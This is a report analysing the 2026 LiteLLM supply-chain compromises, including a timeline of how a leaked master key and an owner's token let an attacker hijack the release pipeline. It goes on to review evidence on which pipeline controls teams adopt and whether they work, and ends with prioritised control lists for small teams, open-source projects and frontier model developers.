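Within three days the developers had replaced the exposed keys, paused releases, pinned their GitHub Actions and removed about 6,000 open branches. They hired Mandiant, Google's security company, to investigate, and Veria Labs independently reviewed the previous 20 versions. On 30 March the developers released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff had planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, as well as a waiting period for new dependencies. They also added a tool that looks for unpinned dependencies and leaked credentials.

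IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the controls in place by October. Releases ran from a private repository and used trusted publishing instead of a stored token. The developers signed their container images and made Docker tags immutable. Only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release.

These controls would have made the March attack much harder to repeat, since an attacker could no longer steal a publishing token from the build environment and use it to upload a package. However, most of them could not stop someone with permission to change the pipeline itself.

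### October: an old key leads to the pipeline

On 21 October, the day of the second attack, LiteLLM thought someone had broken into one of its internal servers, perhaps through a recently patched flaw. The server's logs could contain engineers' GitHub tokens, because the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes included them in its responses. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* reported this theory while the investigation was under way.

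Two days later, LiteLLM published a different explanation, which it called definitive. The attacker had used a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The key controlled a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack* (2026), which details the final account.

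| Date and time in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A settings file containing the platform's master key goes into a public repository. Staff overwrite the file and mark the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revokes the master key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the master key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token that belongs to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
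| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker starts build jobs that send out two engineers' tokens, then deletes the records of those jobs. |
| Start of the week of 21 October | LiteLLM relaxes its approval rule so that any two engineers can start and approve a release. |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the pipeline's source from BerriAI/litellm to Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike repository. |
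| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI, and container images follow at 11:46. |
| 21 October, 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release jobs. |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack. |

The platform had a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the token belonged to the organisation's owner, rather than to a separate service account with limited rights, and gave access to every repository. Anyone who broke into the agent platform could therefore also take over the release pipeline.

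LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so it could release bug fixes more often. The rule still required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker had tokens for both engineers' accounts and did both steps.

A team handling a similar attack should revoke every credential the attacker might have reached, even before it is certain how the attacker got in. LiteLLM began doing this on the first day. If it had acted only on its first theory, which it later revised, it might have patched the server and cleaned up the logs while the master key still worked.

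### Which controls were present, and what happened to them

The table compares the two attacks.

| Control | Kind | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions of build tools | Technical | Absent for Trivy | Present, but the attacker did not need a malicious tool |
| Separate environments for build steps | Technical | Absent | Present, but bypassed because the attacker controlled the publishing workflow |
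| Short-lived publishing credentials | Technical | Absent | Present, but bypassed because the genuine pipeline requested them |
| Revocation of exposed keys | Process | Incomplete at Aqua | Incomplete at LiteLLM |
| Tokens limited to the rights they need | Technical | Absent, since the scanner could read publishing credentials | Absent for the agents' GitHub token |
| Branch protection | Technical | Irrelevant to a direct upload | Present, but overridden with the owner's token |
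| Approval from a device-bound account | Mixed | Absent | Switched off that week |
| Approval by a second engineer | Mixed | Irrelevant to a direct upload | Present, but bypassed with two stolen accounts |
| Signed container images | Technical | Absent | Present, but the pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Refusal of an unexpected source repository | Technical | Irrelevant to a direct upload | Absent or ineffective |
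| Detection by outsiders and removal by PyPI | Mixed | Worked after publication | Worked after publication |

Several of the technical controls worked as designed. Trusted publishing accepted the request to publish because it came from the genuine workflow. The signature correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the images. A user who verified the images against LiteLLM's public key in October, as LiteLLM had instructed, would probably have accepted the malicious version.

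Reviewing the official source code would not have helped either, because the source tagged as version 1.107.0 in the real repository was clean, according to IT-Administrator. The malicious files were only in the packages, so comparing the packages with the official source could have revealed them. LiteLLM had done this by hand after the March attack, when it checked its earlier releases.

### Would any single change have stopped the attack?

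Revoking the master key would have closed the attacker's route. The attacker used the key 136 days after LiteLLM exposed it, so the company had more than four months to complete this simple task. But forgetting to revoke a key breaks nothing and triggers no alarm. The team could detect the mistake with a script that tries every exposed key daily and raises an alarm if any still works.

Giving the agents a token with fewer rights would probably also have stopped the attack, even with the master key still working. An agent that proposes code changes doesn't need to change branch protection or reach every repository. The token would also have had to lack permission to change build workflows, because the attacker stole the engineers' tokens by altering workflows. Restricting the token is the change to make first, since it doesn't rely on staff remembering to revoke every leaked key.

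Keeping the device-bound approval would have blocked the method the attacker used to publish the release, because the stolen tokens could not substitute for the office laptop. A more determined attempt might still have succeeded, because the attacker had an owner's token and might have been able to remove the approval rule, just as they had overridden branch protection. The attacker published 11 days after stealing the tokens, in the same week that LiteLLM relaxed the rule. They may have been waiting for such an opportunity, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

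Stricter branch protection would have achieved less on its own, because an owner can usually change the rules. An alarm for any rule change would have given staff between 31 and 91 minutes to react before the first package appeared. The attack happened early in the morning in LiteLLM's time zone, so the alarm would have had to wake someone.

A check against the expected source could also have caught the malicious container images. Help Net Security reports that the images' build records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A person might easily have missed the extra hyphen, but a program that accepted only BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the images.

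If this check had run inside LiteLLM's release workflow, the attacker could have deleted it or changed the expected name while editing the rest of the workflow. The attacker could not have reached a check on a customer's own system, where an admission controller could have read the build record and refused to start the image. That check would still need a record that the attacker could not falsify, and an attacker who expected the check might have tried to fake the record.

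Users could have protected themselves from both attacks without examining any records. PyPI removed all three malicious versions on the day they appeared, so waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept them out. A lock file would also have protected existing projects until someone chose to update, but neither measure would have stopped the malicious versions from being published.

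These judgements assume that the attacker would not have found another way in. They also depend on LiteLLM's own account of the attack, which it had to reconstruct after the attacker deleted some of the records. The case shows that one owner's token can defeat several controls that appear independent. We cannot tell from it how often hardened pipelines fail, because nobody knows how many attacks LiteLLM's new controls prevented between March and October. The March attackers could publish with one stolen token, while the October attacker needed more. This suggests that the hardening made an attack more difficult, but one case cannot show by how much.

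### How many users were exposed?

The malicious versions were available for a few hours at most. Most of the October times come from TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), which lists the times to the second for some sites.

| Release | Where users could download it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | PyPI | About 40 minutes |
| 1.107.0, October | PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
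| 1.107.0, October | GitHub's container registry | About 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 1.107.0, October | Docker Hub | About 2 hours 33 minutes |

TecnoAndroid also reports that several security companies noticed the October release within six minutes. PyPI did not quarantine it until 13:23, 77 minutes after Upwind's report. That delay left automated builds plenty of time to install the malware.

Besides the tag for version 1.107.0, the container tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images. A company whose settings named one of these tags could have received the malware when a server restarted, without anyone choosing to update. Identifying the image by its digest instead would have prevented this.

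The Vanguard USA reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, used public download data to estimate that users had downloaded version 1.107.0 from PyPI about 49,000 times. Automated builds can download the same package repeatedly, so one person or company may account for many of these downloads. TecnoAndroid reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 92 million times a month, an average of about 220,000 every 1 hour 43 minutes. If that day was typical, most downloads during the attack were of other versions, perhaps because many projects had pinned them.

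Most of the published figures for March are estimates from companies that sell security services. Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar (2026) reports more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files from build systems. These similar totals may all come from the same stolen data, so they do not necessarily confirm one another. A company's presence in the archive also doesn't prove that an attacker used its credentials.

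Wiz saw the attacker test Amazon keys stolen in October, about four and a half hours after taking them, partly to find out which AI models the keys could reach. This fits LiteLLM's conclusion, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that give access to paid language models. Anyone who installed the malicious version had to replace their credentials within hours, because removing the package would not stop the stolen copies from working.

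### What LiteLLM changed after October

After its investigation, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. On 30 October it published another post about why its earlier hardening had failed and what it would change. LiteLLM (2026) reports that it has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3.

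This change would not have stopped the October attack, because the genuine pipeline signed the malicious release. With keyless signing, that pipeline could have obtained a new certificate and signed the same files. Users would still have needed to check the source of the release as well as its signer.

LiteLLM also needed to address the pressure to release quickly, which had led it to relax its approval rule. On 2 November the company announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which receives fixes without the frequent new features of the main version. Fewer urgent releases would give engineers less reason to bypass normal approval. If LiteLLM needs to release faster again, it could approve individual exceptions that expire after one release instead of relaxing the rule for everyone.

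On 12 November, LiteLLM also opened a private registry where customers will receive fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does, so that attackers cannot study a fix while those customers are still vulnerable (LiteLLM, 2026). Users of the existing private enterprise release had escaped the October malware, but the new registry mainly addresses attacks that exploit published fixes. It would protect customers from another pipeline takeover only if the attacker could not publish to it with the same stolen accounts.

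LiteLLM (2026) announced on 23 November that the security company Trail of Bits had helped harden its software and that more fixes would follow.

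## Which controls are used in practice, and what shows that they work?

The LiteLLM case shows how one hardened pipeline failed, but a team choosing controls needs evidence from many projects. Adoption studies show which controls teams use. Laboratory tests and replays of past attacks show whether a control stops an attack. Outcome studies would show whether teams that use a control have fewer real incidents, but hardly any exist.

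### What security-minded companies had adopted

The most detailed adoption figures come from *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025). In 2022 and 2023, Williams interviewed 61 people at nine companies in the United States and Europe that were already working on supply-chain security. The study covers 73 safeguards from ten sets of guidance. For each safeguard, a company scored 0 if it had not started, 1 if it had finished, or one of three scores in between.

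The companies had mostly adopted older, general safeguards. Authentication averaged 1.00, and automated security scanning and role-based training each averaged 0.97. Supply-chain safeguards averaged far lower, with short-lived credentials at 0.22, delivering provenance to customers at 0.08, and using suppliers' bills of materials at 0.03. Several companies were producing bills of materials, but only one had begun to look at the bills of materials for components it used.

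Williams scored the interviews alone, although the companies reviewed the results. The figures are also at least three years old, and ordinary companies would probably score lower. A larger assessment, BSIMM15, comes from Black Duck, which sells software-security products. Williams and Migues report that 21% of the 121 organisations assessed had adopted the activity closest to delivering a bill of materials. Migues helped create the assessment method.

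Public records show which controls are in use without relying on companies' accounts of their own practices. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined four public package registries, including PyPI and npm. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation for their latest release.

A team can also turn a control on and get little from it. The JavaScript installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if its publishing evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release, for example if provenance is missing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found 4,516 public repositories that had enabled the rule. Of these, 588 set both a waiting period for new releases and an age after which pnpm stops checking the evidence. In 157 of the 588, releases reached that age by the time the waiting period ended,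 so the rule checked only packages that the team had exempted from waiting.

### Why teams don't sign or verify

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners at 13 organisations. Their organisations signed products, but often nobody checked the signatures. The main barriers were inadequate infrastructure, expertise and resources. A publisher can add signing as one step in its release job, but every customer has to do some work to verify the signatures.

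Better tools remove only some of these barriers. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about Sigstore. Sigstore made keys easier to manage, but practitioners still had trouble integrating it with existing systems, worried about privacy and met obstacles within their organisations.

Provenance is harder still. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024) lists complex implementation and unclear communication among the main problems, and practitioners found it especially hard to generate provenance for the higher SLSA levels. The study covered more than 1,500 GitHub issues, according to *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025). People usually open an issue when something goes wrong, so the issues are evidence of why teams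 struggle but not of how many do.

There is less evidence about machine-learning practitioners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* includes a survey of 62 people, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models. The researchers recruited them through social media and direct contact without revealing that the survey was about security. Participants saw short loading scripts for two frameworks and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each script.

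With Keras, a widely used framework, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when the script turned on an option called "safe mode", and the number of people worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Yet the same researchers had found ways to run code despite safe mode. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub with security scanners. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reassuring name can make people less careful even when the file isn't safe.

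Some participants in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) wanted technical training for machine-learning engineers, and two thought that basic security hygiene could prevent attacks. These are opinions, not measurements. In October 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* still listed as future work surveys of how developers weigh security when choosing a model.

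### Replaying past attacks

Tests show more clearly whether controls work. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, then checked which releases each rule would have blocked.

| Rule | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one day before installing | 36 | A day's delay |
| Wait seven days | 40 | A week's delay |
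| Refuse weaker publishing evidence | 17 | Blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones |

Waiting worked because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The evidence rule could not help with packages that had never published provenance or similar records. Attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 blocked releases past the rule by adding their own evidence. Of the 16 popular packages the rule blocked, 14 failed because of one legitimate security fix, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand.

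The replay includes only attacks that someone discovered, which biases the result in favour of waiting. It also excludes takeovers of a project's own workflow, such as the October attack on LiteLLM. It cannot show what would happen if everyone waited, because users discover some attacks, as they did with LiteLLM in March. Security companies that scan new releases would still find some malware, but attacks they miss might last longer.

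### Matching attacks to safeguards

Instead of testing one rule, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, asked which of the 73 safeguards would counter the methods used in three well-known cases. They chose SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j, a logging library in which an honest mistake let attackers run commands on many servers. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected 262 candidate reports about the cases and kept 106.
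2. Two researchers coded each action by the attackers using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They found 114 different techniques, 12 of which appeared in all three cases.
3. The team matched techniques to safeguards in four ways: existing cross-references, a language model's judgements, the catalogue's own advice and recommendations in the reports. For the existing safeguards, it kept matches that at least three of the four supported.
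4. It scored each safeguard by multiplying the number of cases by the number of techniques it countered. Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job requires, countered 30 techniques across three cases and scored 90.

The table shows the eight highest-ranked safeguards alongside their adoption at the nine companies.

| Safeguard | Score from Hamer and colleagues | Average adoption from Williams and Migues |
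|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 | 0.81 |
| System monitoring | 87 | 0.81 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 | 0.91 |
| Monitoring changes to settings | 33 | 0.81 |
| Scanning each environment for malware and unusual behaviour | 27 | Not assessed |
| Updating dependencies | 18 | 0.44 |
| Security review of the design | 18 | 0.58 |
| Controlling where information can flow | 15 | 0.67 |

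None of the ten sets of guidance included scanning every environment (including the build environment), supporting the open-source projects that a company depends on (such as by paying maintainers), or forming partnerships to respond to attacks. SLSA included only 7% to 9% of the safeguards relevant to each case because it concentrates on builds, so a company could reach its highest build level and still lack most of them. The most complete guidance, from NIST, included 68% to 71%.

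The scores are a reasonable guide to how many attack techniques a safeguard addresses, but they don't measure how well it works. A safeguard that slightly hinders 30 techniques outranks one that reliably stops the most common technique. Multi-factor login scored only 4, although attackers took over a maintainer's account in six of the 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro replayed. None of the three cases was specifically an attack on machine learning. Williams worked on both studies in the table and on the list of safeguards they share, so the studies are not fully independent.

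### Why real outcomes are so hard to measure

Williams and Migues cite large studies of npm packages in which code review, active maintenance, pinned dependencies and branch protection were most strongly associated with better security outcomes. But these studies had no randomly chosen comparison group, and projects that review every change may also have more staff and more careful maintainers, which could explain the better outcomes. Similarly, Solarin and colleagues found that packages with attestations were easier to rebuild and verify, but mostly because of their projects' other development practices.

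A randomised trial would separate the two effects, but it would have to be very large. Suppose one team in 100 suffers a pipeline attack each year and a control halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 teams with the control and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level.

Attacks also come in waves, so a large number of attacked packages may provide little independent evidence. Santos-Grueiro identified 1,654 attacked npm packages, but they came from only 33 incidents. He estimated that 17.5% of the packages had earlier publishing evidence that pnpm's rule could use, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5% to 43.9% after accounting for the waves.

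A lack of reported incidents doesn't show that a company is secure, because it may have missed an intruder. The SolarWinds intruders got in by September 2019, and nobody discovered the attack until December 2020. Malware counts don't show whether controls work either. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools, counted 512,847 malicious packages in the year to November 2024, 156% more than the year before, but better detection could account for part of that rise.

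The most useful evidence so far that these controls work comes from comparing people who faced the same attack. LiteLLM's official container image avoided the March malware because it pinned its dependencies, while people who installed the new release from PyPI were exposed. In the XZ Utils attack, some Linux distributions, including Debian, introduced new versions in stages, which Hamer and colleagues say reduced the number of affected systems. This supports pinning and staged adoption, but two incidents are too few to show how often either would help.

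### A small team that uses others' models

Because there is so little evidence about how well these controls work, a team should start with those that would have stopped known attacks, take little effort to set up and keep working when people are busy. The setup times below are rough estimates, because these studies did not measure them. The support team would adopt the controls in the following order.

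| Order | Control | Cost | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock packages and model files to digests | A few hours, then a short weekly review | Decide when to update |
| 2 | Hold back routine updates for seven days | A week's delay | Watch for urgent security fixes |
| 3 | Load only safetensors, with custom code turned off | Less than an hour, but some older models won't load | Judge requests for exceptions |
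| 4 | Install and test outside code without access to credentials | One or two days | Find and revoke old keys |
| 5 | Test the converted model and keep the last good version ready | A few hours per release | Judge the replies and decide when to roll back |

Software can enforce the first four controls once someone sets them up. If a week is too long, a one-day wait still provides most of the protection found in the replay. The fifth control depends most on people, but it also catches honest mistakes. The team can add signature checks later, because few publishers sign their models yet.

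### An open-source project that publishes packages or models

A project's users depend on its accounts, so securing those accounts should come first. In the other six of the 12 incidents, the attacker had only a publishing token. Trusted publishing removes the need to store such a token.

| Order | Control | Cost | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require multi-factor login and give each token only the rights it needs | Half a day | Remove access when someone leaves |
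| 2 | Use trusted publishing and revoke stored tokens | One or two hours | Check that the old tokens no longer work |
| 3 | Separate release jobs from tests, shared caches and outsiders' changes | About a day, then slower builds | Review changes to the workflow |
| 4 | Require a second person to approve each release | Hours or days of waiting | Read the release before approving it |
| 5 | Sign releases and record provenance automatically | About a day, then seconds for most releases | Watch the public log for false entries |

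Approval is the hardest of these controls for volunteer maintainers. On npm, a lone maintainer can stage a release and then approve it with a second login factor, which protects against a stolen token but not against the maintainer's own mistakes.

Signing comes last because users often don't check signatures. A project that starts publishing evidence should publish it for every later release, including fixes to old versions. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a JavaScript package, published one security fix by hand, and pnpm's rule blocked it. They released it again through their usual workflow five days later.

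### A developer of frontier models

Practices at the nine companies are only a rough guide to those at frontier developers, which have to protect far more valuable weights and run many AI agents inside their systems. The three highest-ranked safeguards suit both problems.

| Order | Control | Cost | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrict which staff, programs and AI agents can reach weights, training jobs and release systems | Weeks of work, then waits for access | Review permissions and approve exceptions |
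| 2 | Monitor these systems and limit outbound data | Staff on duty day and night, and some delayed transfers | Investigate alarms |
| 3 | Isolate jobs and give them short-lived credentials | Months of engineering | Retire systems that need permanent keys |
| 4 | Tie test results to the exact release candidate and block it if a check fails | Days or weeks per release | Set pass marks and decide on exceptions |
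| 5 | Record provenance from training onwards and serve only approved digests | Months to connect the systems, then up to about half an hour to hash a very large model | Protect the list of approved digests |

Monitoring depends most on people. The release gate needs automatically generated input lists, because public pipelines reused outdated results when developers wrote the lists by hand. Provenance comes fifth because an intruder who controls the earlier systems could make it record a malicious model as genuine.

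A frontier developer with many similar teams could also produce some of the missing evidence by introducing a new control in a randomly chosen half of them and hiring testers to attack both halves. Because testers can attack every team within weeks, this study would need far fewer teams than one that waits for real incidents. The results would still depend on how closely the testers imitated real attackers.
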